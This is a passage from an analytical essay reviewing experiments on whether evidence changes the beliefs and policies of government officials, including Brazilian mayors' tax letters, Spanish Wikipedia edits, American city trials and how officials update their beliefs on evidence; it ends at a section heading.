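The researchers invited 881 randomly chosen mayors by email and text message to a session on raising local tax revenue, and did not invite the other 937. A local instructor explained what an impact evaluation is, showed the mayors a template letter and presented the results of the trials. She emphasised three features of effective letters: the payment deadline, the possibility of fines and audits, and the statement that most people pay on time. The session consisted of a 30-minute talk and 15 minutes of questions, and the mayors left with a printed policy brief. Attendance was 37.9% among the invited mayors and below 1% among the others.

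Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the mayors and the heads of their tax departments. After ten months of calls they had reached somebody in 81% of the municipalities. In the comparison group, 31.7% of respondents said that their municipality sent reminders. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the 95% confidence interval is

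10.3 ± 1.96 × 5.3, or −0.1 to 20.7 points

which just includes zero. The 10.3 points are the effect on the treated. The intent-to-treat effect is that figure multiplied by the difference in attendance between the two groups:

10.3 × 0.37 ≈ 3.8 points

In other words, inviting 881 mayors led about 34 more municipalities to send reminders.

Even with 1,818 mayors, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 15 points or more on those who attended (2.8 times the standard error). If the true effect is 10 points, a study this precise would find a significant result slightly less than half the time. The experiment provides the best available evidence on whether research changes what governments do, but it needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the size of the estimate.

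The estimated effect on the treated may also be slightly too high. The researchers later emailed a link to the policy brief to invited mayors who had missed the session, and the calculation counts any effect of that email as an effect of attending. Few of these mayors clicked the link, and the intent-to-treat estimate does not have this problem.

These results rely on telephone reports because the researchers could not observe tax compliance itself. Mayors who had attended might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But the heads of tax departments, who had not been invited, reported almost the same effect (10.3 points) as the mayors (11.3), so a desire to please the researchers probably explains little of the effect.

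### What moved the mayors

Hjort and colleagues conclude that evidence about the letters changed policy. They also consider simpler explanations, including that the mayors had never heard of reminder letters. They respond that the idea was hardly unknown, since about a third of the comparison group already sent reminders. But the mayors who could still adopt the policy came from the other two-thirds, where it may well have been unknown. If this explanation is right, the mayors didn't need the trial results, but they still lacked a fact and acted when they learned it, as the deficit model predicts.

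The session might instead have reminded mayors that collecting taxes is important. If so, those who attended should also have tried other ways of raising compliance, but the session had no effect on the use of financial incentives for taxpayers. Half of the sessions also coincided with a plenary on municipal finances, so many uninvited mayors were probably hearing about budgets at the same time. Still, a mayor who had just started to worry about taxes might naturally choose the method the instructor had presented.

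The experiment can't test whether recommending the letter without the evidence would have worked just as well. A trusted association hosted the session, and the instructor gave the mayors a template to take home and copy. Some may have copied it without caring whether the effect was 2% or 20%. To find out, researchers would need a third group of mayors who heard the same instructor recommend the same letter without mentioning any trials.

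Respondents' beliefs provide some evidence that mayors took in the numbers. The session gave 12% as the main estimate of the letters' effect. More than a year later, respondents in the comparison group missed this figure by 7 points on average, and attending reduced the error by 1.4 points. The improvement was about the same among tax officials, so mayors seem to have passed the information on. But this measure treats overestimates and underestimates alike. A mayor who would have guessed 25% and now says 15% is more accurate but expects a smaller effect, which would not explain why she started sending letters.

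Pressure is less likely to explain these results than the effects of fact-checks or calls from constituents, because nobody threatened to tell voters anything. Mayors who could not run again were as likely as other mayors to attend and not substantially less likely to adopt the letters, although the experiment was too small to compare these groups precisely.

Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of policy made success more likely. Reminder letters are cheap and need little expertise, and only people who haven't paid their taxes have an obvious reason to dislike them. Mayors also wanted the extra revenue. J-PAL's *Informing Policy with Research in Brazil* puts local taxes at about 15% of municipal revenue, so a 12% rise in them would add just under 2% to the budget, a modest gain for the cost of postage. The timing was also good, since the mayors were about to take office and had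 come to the convention to learn. Equally strong evidence for closing a half-empty school might change nothing, because parents would object and a mayor who believed the evidence could still keep the school open.

### The same evidence from allies and opponents

A Spanish experiment used an even cheaper policy and varied who presented the evidence. An earlier trial had found that small improvements to the Wikipedia pages of Spanish municipalities, such as adding photographs or describing local festivals, raised overnight stays by 9%. In *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024) told local politicians about this result and checked whether anyone then improved the pages. Anyone can edit Wikipedia for free, and left-wing and right-wing politicians equally support improving the pages.

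The experiment covered 5,678 municipalities with some tourism. The researchers randomly divided them into six groups of about 950 and, from May to December 2022, emailed the mayors and the councillors for tourism in five of the groups. Every email came from the same small tourism research centre, and politicians saw who was presenting the evidence only when they opened it. The presenter was a think tank or newspaper on the politician's own side, one on the opposite side, or a professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), who was also one of the researchers. The emails summarised the evidence, listed the recommended changes, and linked to a policy brief or article and to instructions for editing Wikipedia. Two coders who did not know which group each municipality was in then judged whether each edit matched the recommendations.

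| Who presented the evidence | Municipalities with a recommended edit | Difference from no email, in points (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody (no email) | 2.6% | – |
| Opposing think tank | 2.7% | 0.2 (0.8) |
| Opposing newspaper | 3.0% | 0.4 (0.8) |
| LSE professor | 3.5% | 0.9 (0.9) |
| Allied newspaper | 4.2% | 1.7 (0.9) |
| Allied think tank | 4.2% | 1.7 (0.8) |

Across all five groups, the emails raised the share of municipalities with a recommended edit by 1.0 percentage point, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Evidence from an ally raised it by 1.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about two-thirds, while evidence from an opponent had almost no effect. The difference between allies and opponents is statistically significant (p = 0.02).

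The two-thirds difference amounts to only about 32 of the roughly 1,900 municipalities that heard from an ally. It is also slightly less than the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect, so the true effect may be smaller. The coders could not see who had made an edit, and some edits surely came from residents or Wikipedia enthusiasts. Comparing the groups cancels out these edits on average, but they still add noise.

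Politicians opened only about 38% of the emails, and somebody clicked on a link in about 12% of the municipalities. If only those who clicked acted on the advice, an ally's evidence raised adoption among them by about 14 percentage points, close to the Brazilian effect. But the email itself listed the changes, so some politicians may have acted without clicking, and the effect on the typical reader is probably lower.

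Politicians clicked about as often whether the evidence came from an ally or an opponent, so the difference in adoption must have arisen after they saw it. In a later survey experiment, García-Hombrados and colleagues showed local politicians a *Science* study which found that road signs displaying the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents. Compared with politicians who got the study from an opposing think tank, those who got it from an allied one were 18 percentage points more likely to believe it, and those who got it from the LSE were 21 points more likely. The sender therefore affects the third premise, whether officials believe what they read, even on a subject unrelated to party politics.

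The LSE changed politicians' beliefs as much as allied think tanks did, but was only about half as effective at getting pages edited. García-Hombrados and colleagues suggest that alignment also influences whether politicians act on their beliefs. The difference in edits is weak evidence for this, since a gap that large would often arise by chance (p = 0.34). An organisation that is neither left nor right might influence politicians on either side nearly as much as an ally would, which would make it the better choice for a mailing list that includes both.

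The low adoption rates are surprising because the edits are apparently so valuable. García-Hombrados and colleagues calculate that hearing from an opponent instead of an ally costs a municipality an average of €2,192 a year in lost tourism. If that loss comes from a gap in adoption of about 1.4 percentage points, the edits must be worth well over €100,000 a year to a municipality that makes them. Perhaps the original trial overestimated the benefit, or perhaps the politicians never believed a few photographs could be worth so much. Researchers who forecast the results also overestimated adoption, expecting 34% of municipalities to make the edits after hearing from an ally.

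The effort of editing may have put some politicians off. Capozza (2026), in *Policy Diffusion, Popularity Cues, and Ideological Alignment*, registered a follow-up trial for June to October 2026 in which Spanish municipalities are offered a free Wikipedia update and only have to authorise it. If many more pages change than in the first experiment, effort was probably a larger obstacle than doubts about the evidence. The trial also varies whether the emails mention earlier adopters from the politician's own side or the opposing side.

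### Experiments that measured knowledge

The Brazilian and Spanish researchers gave officials a finding and checked whether a policy changed. Other experiments on civil servants mostly measure what they know or value. In *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023) tried to teach deputy ministers in Pakistan to judge evidence for themselves, in particular to distinguish causes from correlations. Despite their title, deputy ministers are civil servants, selected by competitive examination to advise the prime minister and cabinet.

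Development Impact's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes a lottery that gave some of the officials *Mastering 'Metrics*, an accessible textbook on cause and effect, and others *Mindsight*, a self-help book. All of them then wrote assignments summarising their book and explaining how they would use it. Because both groups did similar work, this comparison is fairer than one with officials who got nothing.

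*Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood 2022) reports that the textbook group scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national examinations on research methods and public policy. How much the officials said they valued quantitative evidence rose by 1.32 standard deviations, and their commissioning of randomised trials rose by 300%. The examination results are good evidence that the officials learned something. Their stated values are weaker evidence, because officials who have just written an essay on how they would use these methods know which answer their teachers want. A rise from one trial to four would be a 300% increase, so that figure means little without the starting level.

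The researchers also had the officials make a decision about deworming. *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* calls this a framed field experiment, meaning that real officials make a choice in a situation that researchers have set up. This comes closer to measuring a changed decision than an examination does, but the officials did not have to deal with a budget committee or a rival ministry. Mehmood and colleagues planned a second experiment on whether training increases the use of a tax policy and the amount of tax collected, which would test the fourth and fifth premises much better.

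Rogger and Somani's work on Ethiopian civil servants is also a study of knowledge. Hjort and colleagues list it among experiments on how the beliefs of people in government respond to research findings and new data, and contrast these experiments with their own evidence on policies adopted. Such studies can show that officials are wrong about the places they serve and that a briefing corrects them, but not whether better-informed officials then send the money or the teachers somewhere else.

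Data on individual clinics or schools may be easier to act on than research about what works in general. *Data and Policy Decisions* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2018) studied a system that showed senior health officials in Punjab, Pakistan, how rural clinics were performing. J-PAL's *Personalities and Public Sector Performance in Pakistan* gives the sample as 850 health facilities in 35 districts. After the system highlighted a clinic as performing badly, its doctors were more likely to turn up for work. Officials can telephone a clinic the same day they learn its doctors are missing, whereas acting on evidence that reminder letters work requires setting up a mailing. But the system may have put pressure on the doctors as well as informing senior officials, since the doctors had reason to fear a call from them.

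### Successful trials that American cities dropped

If a lack of information were the main obstacle, we would expect governments to adopt policies that they have tested themselves and found to work. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, checked whether American cities do. Between 2015 and 2019, 67 departments in 30 cities ran 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and other messages to residents. They had help from the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, a UK-based organisation that applies behavioural science to public services. In one trial, a city compared its usual letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler version. On average, the best message in each trial raised the response rate by about 2 percentage points, from 15%.

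The first three premises of the deficit model were about as likely to hold here as they ever are. City staff helped design the messages and received a short report and a presentation of the results. When the researchers contacted staff years later, 14 of the 15 who said they remembered the results recalled them correctly. Lawyers and communications teams had also approved the messages before the trials, which removed many of the usual political and legal objections.

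Yet the cities went on to use a tested message after only 20 of the 73 trials, or 27%. They adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of the others. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending some version of the message before the trial. Cities adopted 14 of 21 changes to existing messages (67%) and 6 of 52 new messages (12%). That gap was 55 percentage points, while experts who forecast the results had expected 11.

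Combining the counts that DellaVigna and colleagues report shows where the evidence was wasted:

| | Significant improvement | No significant improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change to an existing message | Adopted 9 of 10 | Adopted 5 of 11 |
| New message | Adopted 1 of 23 | Adopted 5 of 29 |

Evidence seems to have mattered when the cities were already sending a letter, although with only 21 trials the difference between nine of ten and five of eleven could be due to chance. Good results did not help new messages, and the cities dropped 22 of the 23 that had clearly worked.

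DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends an annual letter about business taxes has someone to print it and a list of recipients, so adopting a better version only means changing the text. A letter created for a trial has no such routine, and nobody sends it again when the trial ends. In all 46 cases where a city did not adopt a new message, it sent nothing afterwards, so the staff had not simply preferred different wording.

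The evidence for other explanations is weaker. The cost of printing and postage cannot be the main reason, because the gap was just as large for emails and texts as for paper. Differences between well-run and badly run cities cannot be the main reason either, because the gap remained in comparisons of trials within the same city. Adoption was more common when a staff member who had worked on the trial was still in the department (33% against 19%), but that difference could be due to chance.

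However, the cities did not choose at random which trials would use new messages. Some departments may have intended a new message as a one-off from the beginning, in which case inertia had little to do with their dropping it. The Behavioural Insights Team tried to test only messages that a city could realistically keep using, which makes this less likely but still possible.

A narrow definition of adoption also misses some of what the cities learned. After 22% of the trials, staff reported using similar techniques in other messages or running trials of their own. This was 26 percentage points more common when the original trial had produced a significant result, after adjusting for other features of the trials. A department might drop a successful text reminder about court hearings but use similar wording for citations. These reports are less reliable than copies of letters, but they suggest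 that evidence can influence a department even when it drops the policy the evidence supports.

DellaVigna and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the Brazilian data and found weaker evidence. In their main model, among municipalities that already sent a letter, the session persuaded about 42% to include all three recommended features, while it persuaded only about 3% of the others to move towards such a letter. But a model in which municipalities adopt the letter and its features together fits equally well. When the researchers counted letters with any two of the features, the estimate for municipalities that already sent a letter was 212%, which is impossible for a share, so the data are probably too noisy to support much of a conclusion about this pattern.

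If American cities had kept using every message that raised the response, and each had continued to work as well as in its trial, the average gain across the 73 trials would have been 2.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.9 points, and almost all of the difference came from the cities' reluctance to keep new messages.

The researchers also asked city staff what would help them to adopt successful messages. Responses came from staff in 25 of the trials whose promising results had not been adopted, and from 45 officials elsewhere. Both groups ranked having decision-makers make it a priority first, ahead of money, training and extra staff, and ranked reminders and stronger evidence last. One respondent said that if evaluation isn't part of what a manager expects, "it falls off their priority list".

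That may help explain why a 45-minute session in Brazil seems to have led to adoption when full trials in American cities often did not. The Brazilian researchers informed the person who sets priorities, just before she took charge, and she could tell the tax department to start sending letters. In the American cities, the people who knew the results best were often departmental staff with other work to do. Seniority alone does not seem to have been enough, since trials involving a department's director were not clearly more likely to lead to adoption. A director may approve a trial but never tell anyone to send the letter again.

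## How officials change their beliefs when shown evidence

The third premise of the information deficit model is that officials believe what they are told. Belief is rarely all or nothing. An official who reads about a study usually has an opinion already and moves part of the way towards the finding:

new belief = old belief + weight × (finding − old belief)

A weight of 0 means that she ignores the finding, and a weight of 1 means that she adopts it outright. Suppose a mayor believes that a preschool programme would raise children's test scores by 0.5 standard deviations, and then learns that a trial elsewhere found a gain of 0.2. If she gives the trial a weight of 0.37, her new belief is

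0.5 + 0.37 × (0.2 − 0.5) ≈ 0.39

She has become less enthusiastic but still expects nearly twice the gain that the trial found.

A Bayesian, meaning someone who follows Bayes' rule, chooses the weight by comparing how uncertain she was with how uncertain the finding is:

weight = variance of old belief ÷ (variance of old belief + variance of finding)

Suppose a mayor estimates the effect of preschool at 0.5 and a trial finds 0.2. If her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the trial has a standard error of 0.1, she should give the trial a weight of 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.8 and lower her estimate to 0.26. If she has run preschools for years, her standard deviation might be only 0.05. She should then give the trial a weight of 0.2 and lower her estimate to 0.44. A small change in belief is therefore a sign of stubbornness only if the official had no good reason to be so sure.

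### What Brazilian officials paid and believed

Hjort and colleagues measured these weights in an experiment separate from the one on reminder letters. They recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, during breaks at conferences in 2017 and 2018. Each official guessed privately, on a tablet, how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. The researchers then offered to sell them the result of a trial from Jamaica, Michigan, Colombia or the United States as a whole.

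Each official got 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets she would pay for a study's result. The tablet drew a random price, and she bought the result only if the price was no higher than her bid. Her best strategy was to bid honestly, since she could overpay if she bid too much and miss a result she wanted if she bid too little. The average bid was 45 tickets. Some officials also traded tickets for gift cards at about 80 cents per ticket, and at that rate the average bid was worth about $36.

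That price is a rough estimate, since it assumes that every official valued a ticket as much as those who traded theirs for gift cards, and all of them were bidding with tickets they had been given. Still, 99% of officials bid something, and those whose municipalities had already run such programmes bid the most. By contrast, 3% of American state legislators clicked through to a brief on child maltreatment. One difference is that the Brazilian officials needed less effort to get the information, because they were already sitting in front of a tablet and were buying a single, simplified number.

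The random price was usually zero, so 80–90% of the officials got the result whatever they had bid. This matters because otherwise only the keenest officials would have seen the evidence. On average, officials gave the first study they saw a weight of 0.37 and a second one 0.26, or about a third overall. The drop makes sense, because someone who has just learned from one study should be surer of her opinion when she sees the next. If the two studies are equally informative, Bayes' rule implies that a first weight of 0.37 should be followed by

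0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37) ≈ 0.27

which is almost exactly what happened. Hjort and colleagues did not ask officials how sure they were, so nobody can tell whether 0.37 was the right weight to begin with.

Officials varied widely around these averages. About 28% did not move at all, 43% moved part of the way, 13% overshot the finding and 15% moved away from it. Rounding explains some of this, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. An official who moved from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times, so the true share who ignored the evidence is probably below 28%.

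Officials bid about 9% more for the results of large studies and gave them more weight, but Hjort and colleagues suggest that they still paid too little attention to sample size. If sampling error is the only reason to doubt a study, a Bayesian's ratio of weight ÷ (1 − weight) should rise in proportion to the number of participants. The Colombian trial was 10.9 times as large as the Jamaican one, but the ratio was only 1.8 times as high. The national American trial was 37.9 times as large as the one in Michigan, but the ratio was only 5.4 times as high.

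A sensible mayor has another reason for doubt, however, which is that the programme might work differently in Brazil. A bigger sample in Colombia does nothing to settle that. The standard error of a trial with n children in two equal groups is about 2/√n standard deviations, or 0.175 for Jamaica and 0.053 for Colombia. If the effect also varies between countries with a standard deviation of 0.15, the comparison becomes

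(0.175² + 0.15²) ÷ (0.053² + 0.15²) ≈ 2.1

which is close to the 1.8 that the officials showed. The same assumption gives about 2.4 for the two American trials, so there the officials responded to sample size more than they needed to. They may have been reasonably cautious about foreign evidence instead of careless about statistics.

However, the officials did not trust the Colombian and Jamaican studies more than the American ones. In a follow-up survey, some said that their municipality had more in common with a developing country, while others preferred the American studies because the standard of living is higher there. The experiment included no Brazilian study, which the officials might have trusted more.

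Hjort and colleagues also looked for motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it suits what one already wants to believe. Officials gave good news about the programme almost the same weight as bad news (a difference of 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.15). If anything, they gave slightly less weight to results that pushed them further in the direction they already leaned. This is encouraging, but early education is an easy subject to judge impartially, since few mayors have much to lose politically from either answer.

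The officials' new beliefs also affected what they wanted to do. At the end, they could bid for practical advice on setting up a programme. Officials bid more if the studies they happened to see had led them to expect larger effects, though bidding for advice is a much smaller step than opening a preschool.

### More weight on good news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found that people gave more weight to good news. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, which showed what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw invented results from two further studies, including one 2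 percentage points above or below their own estimate, and assigned the probabilities again.

Participants gave the new results about 0.17 more weight when the news was good, in an analysis that left out only extreme answers. Among people whose weights fell between 0 and 1, as they should, the gap was 0.08 and could easily be due to chance. Only 55% of the weights fell in that range, so the measure is very noisy. Vivalt and Coville also report that participants paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis.

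The results of the Brazilian experiment and this one differ less than their conclusions suggest. The gaps, 0.02 and 0.17, differ by about 0.15, with a standard error of about 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, one possible reason is that many of Vivalt and Coville's participants had come to a workshop to plan an evaluation of their own programme, and had more reason to hope that such programmes work.

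Even if participants were biased, the consequences look modest. In Vivalt and Coville's simulation, a typical participant who saw six studies of a cash transfer programme would expect enrolment to rise by 4.5 percentage points, while a Bayesian would expect 4.1. The participant would also be too confident, with a 95% interval 2.2 points wide compared with the Bayesian's 3.2.

The policymakers' prior beliefs seem a bigger problem. They expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more confident in their predictions, although they knew less about the programmes. Someone who is too sure of a prior belief will give new evidence too little weight even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly.

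Participants were more careful with money than with probabilities. Vivalt and Coville asked them to divide a small real fund between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one participant's choice. Participants who saw larger effects for cash transfers allocated 7.1 percentage points more of the fund to cash transfers. Those who saw wider confidence intervals allocated 8.4 points less to cash transfers and put most of the difference into research.

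### Subjects that divide the parties

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, surveyed American state and local policymakers about needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and rent control, which are more controversial than preschools and school meals. Expert findings in favour of needle exchanges are more awkward for Republicans, while findings against GMO bans and rent control are more awkward for Democrats. Lee compared policymakers who saw the findings with others who did not, and also compared the same people's answers before and after seeing them. The first comparison is more convincing because asking people the same question twice makes it obvious what the researcher is looking for.

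In Lee's *Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, policymakers from both parties moved their beliefs towards the evidence, whether or not it suited their side. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and got nearly identical results. This rules out most errors in the calculations, but nobody has shown that a new group of policymakers would respond the same way.

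The experiment that Good Authority describes had similar results. Researchers showed 232 elected local officials either strong evidence, from several large studies, or weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme. The evidence concerned cash assistance, rent control, "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws and a policing strategy called focused deterrence. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Conservatives found even the strong evidence on cash assistance less persuasive than others did, but ideology made little difference to how officials rated the evidence on the two crime policies.

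Read together, the rent control results are a little worrying, because officials apparently moved in whichever direction the researchers' chosen evidence pointed. Lee's evidence made policymakers less favourable to rent control, while the strong evidence in the later experiment made officials more favourable by over a point. The two samples differ, and both sets of evidence may be accurate, since rent control can protect existing tenants and still discourage building. But openness to evidence makes officials easier to mislead as well as easier to inform, and the results of these experiments cannot be used to distinguish between the two.

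Other experiments found clear signs of motivated reasoning. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019), in *The role of evidence in politics*, asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret figures on people's satisfaction with public and private service providers. The politicians' prior attitudes to public and private provision biased their readings. Additional evidence strengthened this bias, which the researchers had expected it to overcome. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, in *Biased Policy Professionals*, found the same kind of bias among staff of the World Bank and the British government's aid department, who are supposed to be impartial.

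Lee told policymakers what experts had concluded, whereas the Danish politicians had to interpret a set of numbers themselves. Interpreting numbers leaves more room for wishful thinking, and each extra figure gives politicians another chance to find something they like. Researchers could test this explanation by giving politicians the same figures with and without a sentence stating which provider did better.

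### When a corrected fact changes a position

An official can accept a fact without changing her position, because the position may never have depended on it. In *Do Political Elites Have Accurate Perceptions of Social Conditions?*, Thal (2023) suspected that American politicians oppose help for poor people partly because they underestimate how many are struggling. He asked 1,265 candidates for state legislatures how many residents of their state could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, how many had skipped medical care because of cost, and how many students at the main public university needed loans. He then told a randomly chosen group of them the true figures and asked everyone about 15 policies and opinions.

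Most of the politicians' errors were instead overestimates of hardship. On medical care, 81% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans overestimated the problem. The $400 emergency was the only problem that most Republicans (62%) underestimated. Many candidates therefore learned from the correction that hardship was less common than they had thought. On average, the correction made little difference to candidates' views.

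In the detailed results in Thal's supplemental appendix, Democrats' average support did not change, even though many had just learned that they had exaggerated the problems. Republicans became more supportive on 3 of the 15 questions, by 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. Averaged over all 15, their support rose by 2 points (p = 0.06).

The largest of these changes is hard to explain as the result of a corrected belief. Republicans who saw the true figures on how many people skip medical care became 9 points more supportive of spending on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Yet Republicans had, on average, overestimated how many people skip care, so the figures should have made the problem look smaller. The figures may have made the problem more vivid, or the result may be due to chance.

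Thal also reports larger effects among candidates who already held office, including a 10-point rise in support for a higher minimum wage. If real, these effects would be important because office-holders vote on bills. But they are largest on questions that divide the parties and close to zero where the parties mostly agree, as one would expect if the office-holders who got the figures happened to include more Democrats. Democrats' average support for raising the minimum wage was about 70 points higher than Republicans', so an extra 14 percentage points of Democrats would produce a 10-point gap (0.14 × 70) even if nobody changed their mind. Comparing office-holders within each party would settle whether the figures had an effect.

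Correcting legislators' beliefs about the other party's voters had a clearer effect. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 534 state legislators for *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*. The legislators were fairly accurate about their own party's voters, but greatly exaggerated how hostile and undemocratic the other party's voters were. Those who learned what the other party's voters really thought scored about 31% lower on support for undemocratic practices (p = 0.03). Their hostility towards the other party was about 7% lower, but this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.06).

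The 31% is a change from a low starting level, since few legislators would tell a researcher that they want to break democratic rules. The effect may also be short-lived. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) later ran an experiment on citizens and found that such corrections had no effect when people also saw competing information, which legislators hear about their opponents every day.

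Political identity does not explain well why some of these corrections worked and others did not. If it did, officials should have resisted most when the facts favoured the other side. But the policymakers in Lee's study accepted favourable facts about their opponents, and few subjects are closer to political identity. Identity may matter more when officials have to interpret ambiguous figures themselves, as the Danish politicians did.

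A better explanation for the contrast between Thal's results and Druckman's is that officials' positions depended on the fact in one study but not in the other. A legislator who would bend the rules because she thinks the other side is about to do so no longer has that reason once she learns otherwise. A Republican who opposes a higher minimum wage because he expects it to cost jobs can accept any estimate of how many people are poor and still oppose it. A brief would have to address employment to change his mind. This explanation also fits Lee's results, since evidence about whether a policy works bears directly on whether to support it. However, it comes from comparing a few very different surveys, and none of the surveys asked officials beforehand which facts would change their minds.

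### What officials look for in evidence

An official may believe that one programme does much more good than another without valuing it much more. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked American federal employees how much various programmes were worth, and randomly varied details such as how many people each programme helped. The Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government unit that runs such trials, reports that the sample was 192 employees from 22 agencies.

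Toma and Bell report an elasticity of 0.33, which means that a 1% increase in a programme's impact raised its value in officials' eyes by about 0.33%. If that holds for larger changes too, doubling the impact multiplies the value by

2^0.33 ≈ 1.26

so a programme that does twice as much good seems worth only about a quarter more. One that does ten times as much good seems worth about twice as much.

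In the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, two simple aids made the value officials placed on programmes more sensitive to impact. One showed programmes side by side, and the other combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised the elasticity to 0.53, which means that doubling a programme's impact raised its value to officials by about 44%. People also felt surer of their answers after using them. Officials seem to have had more trouble with the arithmetic than a lack of interest in results. Those with more experience of evaluation were no more sensitive to impact than the others.

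These results seem to conflict with The People Lab's survey experiment, in which the size of a programme's effect influenced local policymakers more than anything else. But The People Lab always showed two programmes side by side, which is one of the aids that Toma and Bell found to work. It also compared large effects with no effect, a difference that is hard to miss. An official can prefer a programme that works to one that does not, and still have little idea how much more to pay for one that works twice as well.

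The local policymakers paid little attention to how reliable the estimated effect was. Increasing a study's sample from 20 to 5,000 participants made them only 3.2 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme, and a statistically significant result added 4.2 points compared with an insignificant one. A successful replication helped only if it found a larger effect than the original study. A large effect was just as persuasive when it came from a focus group as from a randomised experiment.

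Large effects reported in small studies are often overestimates, so an official who chooses programmes by reported effect size and ignores study size will choose many that work less well than expected. The policymakers' greater trust in research that reported large effects makes this worse, because those were the results they had most reason to check.

An experiment described in The Fulcrum suggests that officials care about rigour. State decision-makers were 22% more likely to support a programme if it had rigorous research behind it and an "evidence based" label. But the research and the label were presented together, and the label may have caused most of the increase by telling officials what to conclude from the research.

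The People Lab also used a language model to check what nearly 16,000 research documents report. About 88% describe the evaluation method, which hardly affected the policymakers' recommendations. Only about 30% mention costs and fewer than 12% mention the political context, though both affected the recommendations. Researchers can easily add costs, but only somebody who knows a particular city can say whether its council will support a programme.

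Officials may neglect research methods more because of limited time than because of their attitudes. Toma writes that, in ongoing research with two colleagues, policymakers named lack of time as the main barrier to using research. An official can take in the size of an effect in seconds, but judging whether to believe it takes training and a careful reading of the study. Whoever writes the brief has usually done that reading and can state in a sentence how far to trust the result.

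## Whether informing works better on officials than on the public

The information deficit model has done badly as an account of the public, so people who brief officials need a reason to think officials are different. One possible reason is that officials have more power, which can make informing them worthwhile even if they are hard to inform. Suppose a leaflet persuades 10% of a town's residents that a junction needs a roundabout, while a brief has only a 4% chance of persuading the mayor. The brief could still be the better use of money, because the residents would have to ask the mayor to order the roundabout.

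It is much less clear whether officials are also more likely than citizens to take in a fact, believe it and act on it.

### Arguments for and against a difference

Officials should pay more attention to information than the public does, because they have more power to act on it. A citizen who spends a weekend reading about road safety will almost never change what gets built, so it makes sense for him to ignore the subject, whereas a mayor who reads for an hour might change it. But because the mayor has that power, shopkeepers, contractors and party colleagues also try to influence her, so she has to weigh the facts against more competing pressures than a citizen does.

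Officials may also have stronger reasons to be right, since a mayor whose new junction causes more crashes could lose her job over it. This assumes that voters can tell good decisions from bad ones before the next election. If they can't, she gains more from being popular or loyal than from being right. Holding office also doesn't seem to make politicians less partisan. In five experiments, Bram found local politicians, state legislators and members of the public similarly willing to entrench their own party's power.

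Unlike most citizens, many officials have staff who can read a study for them. But congressional aides make mistakes too, misjudging public opinion in much the same way as state politicians. The Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024) describes Alexander Furnas's similar finding that unelected elites, from government officials to lobbyists, think public opinion is closer to their own than it is. People who work on policy may also overlook the quality of a study, as they did in The People Lab's survey experiment.

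Informing may work less well on officials because they have too much to read. Few state legislators opened Kalla and Porter's dashboard, for example. But citizens also ignore most leaflets, and legislators have been much more willing to accept a visit. Overload is a good reason to doubt that emails work, but it casts less doubt on whether officials respond to what they do read.

Party discipline can stop a legislator from acting on a fact she believes, whereas the secret ballot protects a citizen from such pressure. That pressure matters most in roll calls on issues that divide the parties, and much less for mayors and civil servants or on bills that party leaders don't care about.

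Officials who specialise in a subject tend to become confident about it, so new evidence changes their views less. This is a failure only if they are overconfident, as the policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's survey seemed to be.

Politicians also argue as part of their job, which may make them unusually good at explaining away facts they dislike. But skill at arguing might also make them quicker to notice when the case for their own side is weak.

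### What a fair comparison needs

A researcher can tell which group is easier to inform only by giving both the same information and measuring the same outcome at the same stage between receiving the information and acting on it. Most published results don't allow this comparison. A mayor who chooses to attend a talk and adopts a policy two years later has done far more than a citizen who ticks "agree" a minute after reading a paragraph, so a low adoption rate among mayors would not show that they are harder to persuade.

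How far people can change their estimates also depends on where they start. Someone who expects a programme to have an effect of 5 points can't lower her estimate by as much as someone who expects 30, so it is fairer to compare the share of its original error that each group corrects.

Even if researchers matched everything else, officials would still differ from the public in education, age and interest in politics, because people do not become officials at random. If officials respond differently, the cause may be one of these characteristics rather than the job.

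### The same table for politicians and citizens

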